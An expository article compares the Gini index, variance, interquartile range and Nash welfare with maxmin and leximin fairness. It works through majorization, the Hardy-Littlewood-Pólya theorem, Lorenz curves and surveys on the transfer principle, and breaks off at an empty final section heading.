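# Inequality measures and maxmin fairness: where the Gini index, the variance, quantile ranges and Nash welfare agree and disagree

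## What do inequality measures and maxmin fairness each measure?

An inequality measure is a number that describes how unevenly a group of people share something. The best known is the Gini index, which economists use to compare the income distributions of countries. It is zero when everyone has the same amount, and it rises as the amounts spread apart. Maxmin fairness is a rule for choosing the way of sharing that makes the smallest share as large as possible. Political philosophers know the idea mainly through John Rawls's theory of justice, and network engineers use a version of it to divide the capacity of shared links among competing data flows.

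Equal shares of a fixed sum of money give both the lowest inequality and the highest minimum, so inequality measures and maxmin fairness are easy to confuse. But in many real choices an equal split is impossible or reduces the total, and then the lowest Gini index and the highest minimum can belong to different options. Related criteria include the variance, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles, and Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's amounts. All of these can be compared using a small example in which five people receive 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 units of something.

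### Allocations

An allocation is a list of the amounts that n people receive. Unless it matters who gets which amount, the convenient order is ascending, with x₁ the smallest amount and xₙ the largest. The mean, μ, is the total divided by n. The example is then (3, 4, 6, 8, 9), with a total of 30 and a mean of 6. Sorting discards the names, which economists defend by a principle of symmetry that treats two allocations as equally good and equally unequal if they differ only in who gets which amount.

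The units can be almost anything. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, start from the resources a decision-maker hands out and convert each person's share into a utility, economists' term for how much good the share does its recipient. The utility may simply be the amount received, or it may be a sum of money or a number of quality-adjusted life years, a common unit in health economics. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, chooses the unit to suit the problem, such as distance when a town has to place a post office, or the quantity of vitamins when people share out fruit for their health.

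An amount of 6 has to mean the same for one person as for another, whatever the unit. Otherwise, neither the smallest amount nor the gap between two amounts means anything. Moulin finds a common scale plausible for distances and vitamins, but thinks there is none for people's taste for cake or art.

Each entry in the list is also assumed to be a separate person. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) studies digital platforms on which one owner can hold several accounts. If two people have 10 each and one splits theirs into accounts of 1 and 9, an observer sees (1, 9, 10). The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.3 and the minimum falls from 10 to 1, though neither person has gained or lost anything.

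### Maxmin, leximin and max-min fair allocations

Maxmin scores an allocation by its smallest entry, min(x) = x₁, and a higher score is better. The example scores 3. Any allocation in which the worst-off person gets 4 beats it, and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) ties with it, even though it leaves four of the five people worse off.

Leximin removes most of these ties. It compares the smallest amounts first, then the second smallest if those are equal, and so on. In Moulin's lifeboat example, five people are in the water. Those who get into the boat have a utility of 10, and those who swim have a utility of 1. Saving two people gives (1, 1, 1, 10, 10) and saving three gives (1, 1, 10, 10, 10). Maxmin ranks the two outcomes equally because the smallest utility is 1 in both. Leximin ranks saving three higher because the third-smallest utility is 10 instead of 1. Leximin also ranks (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) above (3,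 3, 3, 3, 3) because its second-smallest amount is larger.

Moulin points out that leximin, unlike maxmin, cannot be represented by a function that gives the better allocation a higher number. But both rules use only the order of the amounts. Suppose an analyst decides to measure each amount by its square, so that (1, 5) becomes (1, 25) and (10, 13) becomes (100, 169). Leximin and maxmin rank the second allocation higher both before and after the change, but the variance ranking reverses. Before the change, (1, 5) is more spread out than (10, 13), with a variance of 4 against 2.25. Afterwards it is less spread out, with a variance of 144 against about 1,190.

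Engineers usually define the fair allocation directly, without first ranking all allocations. Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, start with the feasible allocations, which are those the constraints permit. They call a feasible allocation max-min fair if any increase for one person requires a decrease for someone who has the same amount or less. In symbols, let xₛ be the amount that allocation x gives person s, with the amounts left unsorted. Then a feasible x is max-min fair if, for every feasible y and person s with yₛ > xₛ, there is a person t with yₜ < xₜ ≤ xₛ.

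Suppose two data flows share a link of capacity 8. Before reaching it, the first flow crosses a link of capacity 7 and the second a link of capacity 3. A procedure called water-filling raises both rates together until a link is full. The second flow's rate stops at 3, when its own link is full. The first flow's rate keeps rising to 5, when the shared link is full. The resulting allocation, (5, 3), is maxmin fair because the second flow cannot gain at all, and the first can gain only by taking from the second, which has less.

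Maximizing the minimum is not enough to single out the max-min fair allocation. The allocation (3, 3) also has a minimum of 3, the highest possible, but it leaves two units of capacity idle. Radunović and Le Boudec consider this the main problem with plain maxmin, since an allocation can maximize the minimum even when someone could still gain at no one else's expense. The max-min fair allocation never has this defect. When it exists, it is unique and is the only allocation that leximin ranks highest.

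A max-min fair allocation does not always exist. If the only feasible allocations are (1, 3) and (3, 1), moving from either to the other gives more to the person with 1 by taking only from someone who has more, so neither allocation qualifies. Leximin ranks the two equally. Radunović and Le Boudec regard such cases as artificial and know of no real network that produces them. They prove that a max-min fair allocation exists whenever the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex (convex means that any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible).

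In philosophy the idea belongs to Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only in the arrangement that most benefits the least advantaged. This principle is much less like a formula than the engineers' definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it applies to the choice of a whole economic system, and the "least advantaged" are the class with the lowest expectations of income and wealth, such as unskilled workers, rather than the worst-off individual. Scoring a list of five numbers by its minimum uses the structure of Rawls's principle but omits most of his theory. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also warned against confusing the criterion with the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the best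 worst case.

### Measures of spread

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

V = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

In the example the distances are −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3. Their squares add up to 26, and a fifth of that is 5.2. (Statisticians who estimate a variance from a sample divide by n − 1; here the five people are the whole population, so the divisor is n.) The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, about 2.28, and the standard deviation divided by the mean is the coefficient of variation:

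CV = √V / μ

which comes to 0.38.

Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, distinguished absolute measures, which are in units of income, from relative measures, which are pure numbers. The standard deviation is absolute, and dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is relative. If everyone's amount doubles, the standard deviation doubles, the variance quadruples, and the coefficient of variation does not change.

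The Gini index starts from the gaps between people and makes no use of their distances from the mean. Take every ordered pair of people, including each person paired with themselves, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The ten distinct pairs in the example have gaps of 1, 3, 5, 6, 2, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 32. Counting each pair in both directions makes 64. Then G = 64 / (2 × 25 × 6) = 0.213. For longer lists there is a quicker form that uses each person's rank i, counting up from the poorest:

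G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n²μ)

With five people the rank weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the sum is −12 − 8 + 0 + 16 + 36 = 32, and 32/150 is again 0.213. Each amount's weight in the index depends only on the person's rank, which is easier to see in the rank form than in the pairwise form.

The index is named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, but historians differ over when it first appeared. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, trace it to a 1912 book, where they count 13 formulations. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, finds only the numerator there, the mean difference between pairs, and dates the full ratio to a 1914 article. Gini's 1914 ratio leaves out pairs of a person with themselves, so it averages over n(n − 1) gaps instead of the n² used today. On that version, the example's index is 0.267, and the maximum is 1, reached when one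 person has everything. The modern formula, which Pellegrino credits to a 1915 note by Gaetano Pietra, has a maximum of (n − 1)/n, or 0.8 for five people.

Pietra's version, the index used today, doesn't change when a population is duplicated. Two copies of the five people make a group of ten who hold 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The inequality seems unchanged, and Pietra's index stays at 0.213, but Gini's ratio of 1914 drops from 0.267 to 0.237. Pietra's version is therefore better for comparing a small country with a large one.

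The interquartile range is the simplest of the four measures. It is the gap between the upper quartile, the amount three quarters of the way up the ordered list, and the lower quartile, a quarter of the way up:

IQR = Q₃ − Q₁

Software packages use several conventions for finding quartiles in a short list. With five people, the natural choice is the second and fourth values, so the quartiles here are 4 and 8 and the interquartile range is 4. Other quantile ranges also compare the values at two positions in the list, but use different positions.

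Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the product of all the amounts, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. For the example this is 5,184. Products of many numbers become unwieldy, so it is common to report the geometric mean instead, the n-th root of the product, which puts the score back in the original units:

NW = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The fifth root of 5,184 is 5.53. Moulin uses a third form, the sum of the logarithms of the amounts, and all three rank allocations identically as long as every amount is positive. A higher Nash score is better, whereas a higher score on any of the four measures of spread means more inequality. The Nash score rises when anyone gains, and with a fixed total it is highest at equal shares, so it reflects both the level and the spread of the amounts.

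### Progressive transfers

The most widely accepted requirement on an inequality measure is the transfer principle, under which a progressive transfer must lower measured inequality. In a progressive transfer, a richer person gives a poorer person an amount smaller than the gap between them. For example, if the person with 8 in (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) gives 1 unit to the person with 4, the result is (3, 5, 6, 7, 9), with the same total and mean. The weak form of the principle requires only that the transfer does not raise measured inequality.

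The size of a transfer is limited because moving more than half the gap makes the two amounts unequal again. If two people have 8 and 4, a gap of 4, moving 2 units gives each of them 6. Moving 3 leaves them with 5 and 7, the same amounts as moving 1 but with the people swapped, and moving 4 only swaps their original amounts. Yaish and colleagues allow transfers up to half the gap, while Dalton and Moulin also let the two people trade places. The choice makes no difference for any measure that satisfies symmetry.

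The transfer principle is named after Pigou and Dalton. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person of similar temperament must increase total satisfaction, since it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Dalton, who cited an earlier book by Pigou, turned this claim about welfare into a test for inequality measures. Since nobody knew exactly how welfare depends on income, he proposed laying down a few general principles and checking which measures obeyed them. He also saw that if a series of such transfers turns one allocation into another, the second is indisputably more equal. Mathematicians have since developed this idea under the name majorization.

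The standard deviation and the mean difference both passed Dalton's test, but the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, failed it. If the person with 9 in the example gives half a unit to the person with 8, both have 8.5. The variance falls from 5.2 to 5.1 and the Gini index from 0.213 to 0.207, but the mean deviation stays at 2, because one person moves half a unit closer to the mean and the other moves half a unit further from it. The mean deviation therefore satisfies the weak form of the principle but not the strict one. Dalton rated the quartile measure then in use somewhere between the mean deviation and the two measures that passed, since it responds to a transfer only if the transfer moves a quartile.

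Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, point out that Pigou and Dalton left room for several readings of the transfer principle, and that the literature since about 1970 has settled on one. They argue that this reading may not match how people perceive inequality. It is still the standard definition, and the variance, the coefficient of variation and the Gini index all satisfy it in its strict form.

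### Spread and level

The table gives the scores for the example, for the allocation after the transfer of 1 unit from 8 to 4, and for the example with everyone's amount doubled.

| Measure | (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) | After the transfer: (3, 5, 6, 7, 9) | Everyone doubled: (6, 8, 12, 16, 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5.2 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| Gini index | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.213 |
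| Interquartile range | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 5.53 | 5.63 | 11.07 |

The transfer lowers all four measures of spread but leaves the minimum unchanged, because the person with 3 took no part in it. Leximin ranks the new allocation higher because the second-lowest amount rises from 4 to 5. Doubling every amount raises the minimum from 3 to 6, a large improvement by the maxmin standard, but does not change the Gini index or the coefficient of variation. It increases the variance and the interquartile range, so anyone who judged allocations by either measure would have to call the richer allocation worse.

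An inequality index measures the spread of the whole list, while maxmin measures only the level of the worst-off person. A list can therefore be perfectly equal and still score very low on maxmin. The list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has zero inequality on every index in the table, but all five people are worse off than they are in the example.

In 1920, Dalton argued that a measure of inequality should represent the welfare lost because incomes are unequal. He compared economists' concern with unequal incomes to a farmer's concern with uneven rainfall, which matters because of its effect on the crop. Gini replied the following year. According to Pellegrino, he said that the Italian methods had a different purpose, which was to estimate the inequality of incomes and wealth regardless of how income relates to welfare.

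## When must all the measures agree?

Suppose two allocations divide the same total among the same number of people. If the poorest k people in the first together hold at least as much as the poorest k in the second for every k, and more for some k, then the variance, the Gini index, Nash welfare and leximin must all favour the first.

### Majorization

It is rarely obvious from two lists of numbers whether a series of progressive transfers, Dalton's sign of a more equal allocation, leads from one to the other. The way to find out is to sort both lists in ascending order and work out the running totals, which are what the poorest person has, what the two poorest have together, and so on up to the whole group. If the grand totals are equal and every running total is at least as high in x as in y, mathematicians say that y majorizes x. In symbols:

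x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ y₁ + … + yₖ for every k from 1 to n − 1, and x₁ + … + xₙ = y₁ + … + yₙ

The list that majorizes the other is the more unequal one, which takes some getting used to.

Three people can divide 12 units as (0, 6, 6), (1, 5, 6) or (4, 4, 4). The running totals, starting from the smallest share, are 0, 6, 12 for the first list, 1, 6, 12 for the second and 4, 8, 12 for the third. No running total falls from one list to the next, so (0, 6, 6) majorizes (1, 5, 6), which majorizes (4, 4, 4). Every list with a total of 12 majorizes the equal split, and (0, 0, 12) majorizes every other list.

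Many texts define majorization by counting from the richest person down. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026), a paper about dividing resources among agents, requires the j richest people together to have at least as much in the majorizing list as in the other, for every j. This is equivalent to counting from the poorest person up, because both lists have the same total.

G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya set out the theory of majorization in 1929 and in their 1934 book *Inequalities*. According to Mosler, in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, economists took no notice of it until the late 1960s. Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, writes that researchers in several fields reinvented the idea under other names, and that Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin first brought the scattered results together in a 1979 book.

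### The Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya theorem

The theorem's importance lies in connecting transfers, running totals and judgements of welfare. For two allocations x and y with the same total, these four statements are equivalent, so if one is true they all are:

- A finite number of progressive transfers and reorderings turns y into x.
- The k poorest people together have at least as much in x as in y, for every k.
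- The sum u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) is at least as large as u(y₁) + … + u(yₙ) for every concave function u, meaning one in which an extra unit never adds more for someone who already has more.
- Every Schur-convex index scores x as no more unequal than y.

An index is Schur-convex (after the mathematician Issai Schur) if it never falls when an allocation is replaced by one that majorizes it. Kleiber (2017), in *Majorization and the Lorenz order in statistics, applied probability, economics and beyond*, calls the terminology unfortunate because the property means that the index respects the majorization ranking, not that it is convex in the ordinary sense.

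A transfer that keeps everyone in the same order raises each running total that includes the recipient but not the donor, and does not change the others. For example, moving 1 unit from the second person to the first turns (0, 6, 6) into (1, 5, 6). The poorest person's amount rises from 0 to 1, while the two poorest still have 6 between them because the unit stayed within the pair. A transfer that changes the order is equivalent to several smaller transfers with reorderings in between.

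To get from running totals back to transfers, take each transfer from the poorest person who has more than their target and give it to the nearest poorer person who has less than theirs. The amount is the most that can be moved without taking either person past their target. To turn y = (1, 5, 6) into x = (4, 4, 4), the person with 5 first gives 1 unit to the person with 1, which makes the list (2, 4, 6). The person with 6 then gives 2 units to the person with 2. Each transfer brings at least one person to their target and the last brings two, so n people never need more than n − 1 transfers. The condition on running totals ensures that there is always a poorer person to give to. If someone had too much and nobody poorer had too little, the poorest people would hold more in y than in x, contrary to the assumption.

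Progressive transfers also raise any concave sum or leave it unchanged, because the units the poorer person gains count for at least as much as the units the richer person loses. If u is the square root, the sums for the three lists are 4.90, 5.69 and 6.

To get back from concave sums to running totals, choose a function u that counts each person's amount only up to a cap, u(t) = min(t, c). It is concave because a unit counts in full below the cap and for nothing above it. Set the cap at yₖ, the amount of the k-th poorest person in y. Everyone richer than that person in y counts as yₖ, so the capped sum for y is

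(y₁ + … + yₖ) + (n − k)yₖ.

The capped sum for x is at most (x₁ + … + xₖ) + (n − k)yₖ, since capping never increases anyone's amount. If the capped sum for x is at least as large as the one for y, then x₁ + … + xₖ must be at least y₁ + … + yₖ. The cap can be read as a poverty line. One allocation majorizes another with the same total exactly when, for every poverty line, the combined shortfall of the people below the line is at least as large in the first allocation as in the second.

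Finally, a Schur-convex index is by definition no higher in x when all the running totals are no lower in x. Conversely, the amount held by the n − k richest people is a Schur-convex index for each k. So if all Schur-convex indices are no higher in x, all the running totals are no lower.

Mosler shows that a function is Schur-convex exactly when it is symmetric and satisfies the weak form of the transfer principle, so we can check the familiar measures one transfer at a time. If a person with b gives δ to a person with a, the variance falls by 2δ(b − a − δ)/n, which is positive whenever the transfer is smaller than the gap. If the donor has rank j, the recipient has rank i and the order does not change, the Gini index falls by 2δ(j − i)/(n²μ). Both measures are therefore Schur-convex, and so is the coefficient of variation. Nash welfare gives the same ranking because the logarithm is concave.

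| Allocation | Variance | Gini index | Nash welfare (product) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6, 6) | 8 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 5, 6) | 4.67 | 0.278 | 30 | 1 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 64 | 4 |

The variance and the Gini index satisfy the strict form of the principle, so they are lower for x than for y unless x is a reordering of y.

The interquartile range is not Schur-convex, so the theorem does not cover it. In the distribution (3, 4, 6, 8, 9), if the person with 4 gives half a unit to the person with 3, the lower quartile drops from 4 to 3.5 and the interquartile range rises from 4 to 4.5, even though the transfer was progressive.

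### Lorenz curves and social welfare

Economists usually encounter majorization as a comparison of Lorenz curves. A Lorenz curve shows, for each fraction of the population, the share of the total that the poorest people in that fraction hold. For (1, 5, 6), the poorest third has 8% and the poorest two thirds have 50%. For (0, 6, 6) the shares are 0% and 50%, and for (4, 4, 4) they are 33% and 67%. When two allocations have the same total, these shares are the running totals divided by the same number, so one allocation majorizes another exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere above the other's. The curves may touch, as those of (0, 6, 6) and (1, 5, 6) do at two thirds.

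Anthony Atkinson interpreted the theorem in economic terms in 1970. He imagined a social planner who adds up u(income) over everyone, where u is increasing and concave. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, explain that the planner uses the same u for everyone, and that u need not be anyone's actual utility function. The concavity of u expresses the planner's aversion to inequality. Atkinson showed that, when two income distributions have the same mean, every such planner finds the first at least as good as the second exactly when the first's Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the second's.

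This is useful in practice because a statistician can see what all inequality-averse planners would choose without knowing how averse any of them is. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, call the result surprising because it assumes only that the planners' functions are increasing and strictly concave. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge and colleagues (2017), Atkinson learned of Kolm's work only after a journal had accepted his 1970 article.

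The same issue of that journal carried an article by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on comparing risks. Gajdos and Weymark show that the mathematics is the same as for comparing inequality. If the three amounts in a list are equally likely outcomes of a gamble instead of the holdings of three people, a concave u describes someone who dislikes risk, and every such person likes the gamble (1, 5, 6) at least as much as (0, 6, 6). Mosler connects the two readings by imagining someone who judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being in each position in it.

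Atkinson's planners all add up separate contributions, so the value of one person's income does not depend on what others have. This excludes welfare judgements that use the Gini index, in which a person's weight depends on rank, and maxmin, which is not a sum. *Notes on the measurement of inequality* (Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett, 1973) removed the restriction. *The measurement of welfare change* (Bossert and Dutta, 2018) gives the result that, of two distributions with the same mean, one has higher welfare for every Schur-concave welfare function if and only if its Lorenz curve is higher. (A function is Schur-concave if its negative is Schur-convex.) This much larger class of planners therefore agrees on the same comparisons as Atkinson's.

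Computer scientists have recently used majorization for the same reason. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* compares allocations directly by majorization, whereas earlier work chose particular objectives. *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that most objectives meant to promote equity are Schur-convex or Schur-concave.

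### Maxmin and leximin

Maxmin agrees weakly with majorization. If y majorizes x, the running totals for k = 1 give x₁ ≥ y₁, so the worst-off person has at least as much in x, and maxmin never ranks y above x.

Maxmin can be indifferent, though. Moving 3 units from the person with 9 to the person with 2 turns (1, 2, 9) into (1, 5, 6), and the running totals change from 1, 3 and 12 to 1, 6 and 12. The transfer lowers the variance from 12.67 to 4.67 and the Gini index from 0.444 to 0.278, and it raises the product from 18 to 30. The minimum is 1 in both lists, so maxmin ranks them equally.

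Leximin always strictly favours x, unless the two lists are reorderings of each other. Let m be the first position at which the two lists differ when sorted from smallest to largest. The amounts before m are the same in both lists, and majorization requires the running total at m to be at least as high in x, so xₘ must be at least yₘ. Since the two amounts differ, xₘ is larger, which is the condition for leximin to favour x. In the example, the lists first differ at the second position, where x has 5 and y has 2.

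### When Lorenz curves cross

Majorization is only a partial ranking. If x has the higher running total for one k and y has it for another, neither majorizes the other and their Lorenz curves cross. By the theorem, some concave sum then ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, and some Schur-convex indices disagree in the same way. Two particular measures, such as the Gini index and the variance, may still agree, but they need not.

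Running totals can cross only when there are at least three people. With two people and a fixed total, the only running total that can differ is the poorer person's amount, so one allocation always majorizes the other unless they are the same. The Gini index, the variance, Nash welfare and maxmin then all rank the allocations the same way. With three or more people, they can disagree even when the total is fixed.

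Leximin can prefer one allocation to another even when majorization does not rank them. Leximin ranks (2, 2, 8) above (1, 5, 6) because the smallest amount is 2 instead of 1. But the two poorest people have only 4 between them in (2, 2, 8), against 6 in (1, 5, 6), so the curves cross. Once leximin finds a difference, it ignores everyone further up the list, whereas majorization imposes a condition at every position. However, *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) proves that for feasible sets with a particular combinatorial structure, the leximin allocation also has the highest running total at every position.

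### Is a progressive transfer always equalising?

The agreement among these measures is only as persuasive as the transfer principle behind it. Someone who thinks a progressive transfer can make a society more unequal has no reason to accept majorization as a test of equality, however many indices agree with it.

Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, give a reason to doubt that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one always reduces overall inequality. Suppose four people have (1, 3, 5, 7), and the richest gives 1 unit to the second richest. The result is (1, 3, 6, 6). The top two are now equal, but the recipient's gap with the poorest person has grown from 4 to 5, and the gap with the second poorest from 2 to 3. A transfer always brings two people closer together, but it often moves them away from others. Chateauneuf and Moyes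 find it surprising that economists have for so long treated less inequality between two people as less inequality overall.

They propose three weaker principles, each accepting only some progressive transfers as equalising. The table applies them to (1, 3, 5, 7). Where several people share the giving or receiving, each of them gives or receives half a unit.

| Principle | Condition on the transfer | Example of an accepted result |
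|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | The donor is richer than the recipient | (1, 4, 4, 7) |
| Solidarity among the rich | Everyone richer than the donor gives the same amount | (1, 4, 4.5, 6.5) |
| Solidarity among the poor | Everyone poorer than the recipient receives the same amount | (1.5, 3.5, 4, 7) |
| Solidarity on both sides | Both of these conditions hold | (1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5) |

Each of the new principles corresponds to a way of comparing allocations with equal totals. Transfers with solidarity on both sides can turn y into x exactly when no gap between two positions is larger in x than in y. With solidarity among the rich, they can do so exactly when nobody's combined distance from the people above them is larger in x. With solidarity among the poor, they can do so exactly when nobody's combined lead over the people below them is larger in x. Each condition implies majorization,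 so whenever one of them holds, the Gini index, the variance and leximin still agree. But the conditions hold for fewer pairs of allocations than majorization does, so they leave more comparisons open.

Adopting a weaker principle makes no difference to anyone who judges allocations by a sum of u(amount). Moving from (0, 4, 8) to (4, 4, 4) shrinks every gap and counts as equalizing under all four principles. For the sum not to fall, 2u(4) must be at least u(0) + u(8). The same argument for other amounts forces u to be concave, and if u is concave, no progressive transfer lowers the sum. Chateauneuf and Moyes conclude that the additive approach cannot distinguish the four principles. This applies to Nash welfare when it is written as a sum of logarithms.

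Welfare functions that weight people by rank are more flexible. For three people, the Gini index corresponds to a weighted average that gives the poorest person's amount a weight of 5/9, the middle person's 3/9 and the richest person's 1/9. The transfer principle holds if the weights never increase from poorer to richer people. Solidarity on both sides requires only that the richest person has no more than a third of the weight and the richest two no more than two thirds. Weights of 50%, 20% and 30% meet this looser condition, but the richest person's weight exceeds the middle person's. With these weights, a progressive transfer that turns (1, 5, 6) into (1, 5.5, 5.5) lowers the score from 3.3 to 3.25.

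### What people say in surveys

In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell (1992) tested such judgements with a questionnaire of numerical and verbal questions. The students who answered it did not universally accept the transfer principle. Amiel and Cowell (1999) later wrote a book on whether the standard axioms match public perceptions.

In five later studies, students answered the same questions about five people's incomes, usually starting from (2, 5, 9, 20, 30). Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) collected the results. When 1 unit went from the richest person to the poorest, between 54% and 80% of students judged the original incomes more unequal. When the unit went from the person with 9 to the person with 5, between 33% and 40% said the same in four of the studies, and 58% in the fifth. Only 10% to 26% answered every question as the transfer principle requires. The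 lowest figure comes from *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?* (Amiel, Cowell and Slottje, 2004), a survey of economics students at 17 American universities.

Such answers may reflect confusion as well as principle. *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* (2016) points to puzzling and inconsistent answers in Amiel and Cowell's data and suggests that a better questionnaire would produce fewer of them.

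Aymeric and Magdalou's own survey was larger and was the first to test the weaker principles directly. In January 2021 they recruited 1,028 people online, using quotas to make the sample representative of the French population. Respondents compared pairs of income lists for five people who differed only in income. They could choose one list as less unequal or call the two equivalent, which was also the answer for anyone who couldn't decide. Each respondent saw four starting lists, such as (2, 6, 10, 14, 18), and ten possible one-unit transfers for each. For each list, they also answered a test question comparing it with an equal split of 10 each. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the four principles, stated in words.

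Only 448 people, 44% of the sample, chose the equal split in all four test questions, and 205 never chose it. Aymeric and Magdalou therefore reported results for everyone and for the 448 separately. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted each kind of transfer as equalising. In the numerical columns, each kind excludes the more restricted kinds, so the last row covers only transfers among the three middle people.

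| Transfer | Numbers, everyone | Numbers, no test errors | Words, everyone | Words, those who found the questions clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidarity on both sides | 45% | 67% | 51% | 69% |
| Solidarity among the poor | 42% | 59% | 48% | 62% |
| Solidarity among the rich | 38% | 52% | 49% | 64% |
| No solidarity required | 32% | 39% | 46% | 57% |

Across all the numerical transfers, 38% of answers in the full sample accepted them as equalising, and 52% among the 448. Among the 448, 34% of answers called the two lists equivalent and only 14% said that the transfer had increased inequality. For transfers among the three middle people, 42% were neutral and 18% said inequality had risen. The abstract's statement that up to 60% of respondents reject standard transfers holds only if neutral answers count as rejections. But a neutral answer is compatible with the weak form of the principle,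 as Aymeric and Magdalou acknowledge. The survey is therefore strong evidence against the strict form as a description of public opinion, but much weaker evidence against the weak form, which is all that the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya theorem needs.

The order of the four kinds of transfer by acceptance is more robust than the acceptance rates themselves. In the numerical questions, the order was the same for men and women and hardly depended on the starting list. Education mattered more. Acceptance of the transfer from the richest person to the poorest rose from 46% among people who had not reached high school to 71% in the most accepting group. It is hard to believe that over half of the least educated group really think that transfer fails to reduce inequality, and Aymeric and Magdalou suspect that some of them had trouble with the numbers. In the verbal questions, the differences between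 principles were smaller, and several were not statistically significant.

A transfer with solidarity among the poor, or on both sides, always raises the poorest person's amount, so maxmin strictly favours the result. The other numerical transfers in the survey left the poorest person's amount unchanged. Respondents without test errors accepted 67% and 59% of the transfers that helped the poorest person, but only 52% and 39% of the rest. Many people evidently do consider the poorest person when they judge inequality, though a pure maxmin judge would have been indifferent to all the other transfers.

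Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated a welfare function for each of the 448 respondents. For about 70% of them, a function that weights people by rank fitted better than a sum of powers of income. In the rank-based function, a single number controls how strongly the weights favour the poor. The Gini index corresponds to a value of 2, and the median estimate was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting algorithm. Estimates varied widely between respondents, with the middle half running from about 1.3 or 1.4 to between 5 and 6.3.

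That formula forces the weights to either rise or fall steadily with rank. When Aymeric and Magdalou let the weights take any pattern, only 10% of respondents had weights consistent with the transfer principle according to one algorithm, and 36% according to the other. About 76% had weights consistent with solidarity on both sides. Yet the median weights were again close to those of the Gini index. These medians are calculated separately at each point of the weighting curve, so together they need not describe any actual respondent. The gap between 10% and 36% suggests that 40 answers per person are too few to determine the weights precisely. Aymeric and Magdalou conclude that the Gini index represents the preferences of very few individuals, but those of the median individual relatively well.

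## Why do the Gini index and the variance disagree with maxmin when the total is fixed?

When two allocations have the same total and their Lorenz curves do not cross, the Gini index, the variance and maxmin never rank them in opposite orders. If the curves cross, the three criteria can agree or disagree in any combination. The table shows three pairs of allocations among three people. The two allocations in each pair have the same total, and maxmin favours the one in the lower row.

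| Allocation | Running totals | Minimum | Gini index | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6, 6) | 0, 6, 12 | 0 | 0.333 | 8 |
| (1, 1, 10) | 1, 2, 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| | | | | |
| (0, 5, 9) | 0, 5, 14 | 0 | 0.429 | 13.56 |
| (2, 2, 10) | 2, 4, 14 | 2 | 0.381 | 14.22 |
| | | | | |
| (0, 9, 9) | 0, 9, 18 | 0 | 0.333 | 18 |
| (1, 6, 11) | 1, 7, 18 | 1 | 0.370 | 16.67 |

By both the Gini index and the variance, (0, 6, 6) is much more equal than (1, 1, 10), although one person in it has nothing. The allocation (2, 2, 10) has a lower Gini index than (0, 5, 9) but a higher variance, so only the Gini index agrees with maxmin. Between (0, 9, 9) and (1, 6, 11), only the variance agrees with maxmin. Both measures can agree with maxmin even when the Lorenz curves cross. The curves of (3, 4, 11) and (0, 9, 9) cross, but (3, 4, 11) has a higher minimum, a lower Gini index (0.296) and a lower variance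 (12.67).

*Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of sharing 14 items among three people, (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10). Congestion, the total number of pairs of items that each person holds, is 46 for (0, 5, 9) and 47 for (2, 2, 10). Someone with h items holds h(h − 1)/2 pairs, so when the number of items is fixed, congestion depends only on the sum of squares and ranks allocations as the variance does. The envy sum, which adds up the gaps between people as the Gini index does, is 18 for (0, 5, 9) and 16 for (2, 2, 10). Lower scores are better, so the variance favors (0, 5, 9), while the Gini index and maxmin favor (2, 2, 10). The paper also proves that, in the problem it studies, the same allocation is best under all these criteria, even though they can rank other allocations differently.

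### How each measure weighs a transfer

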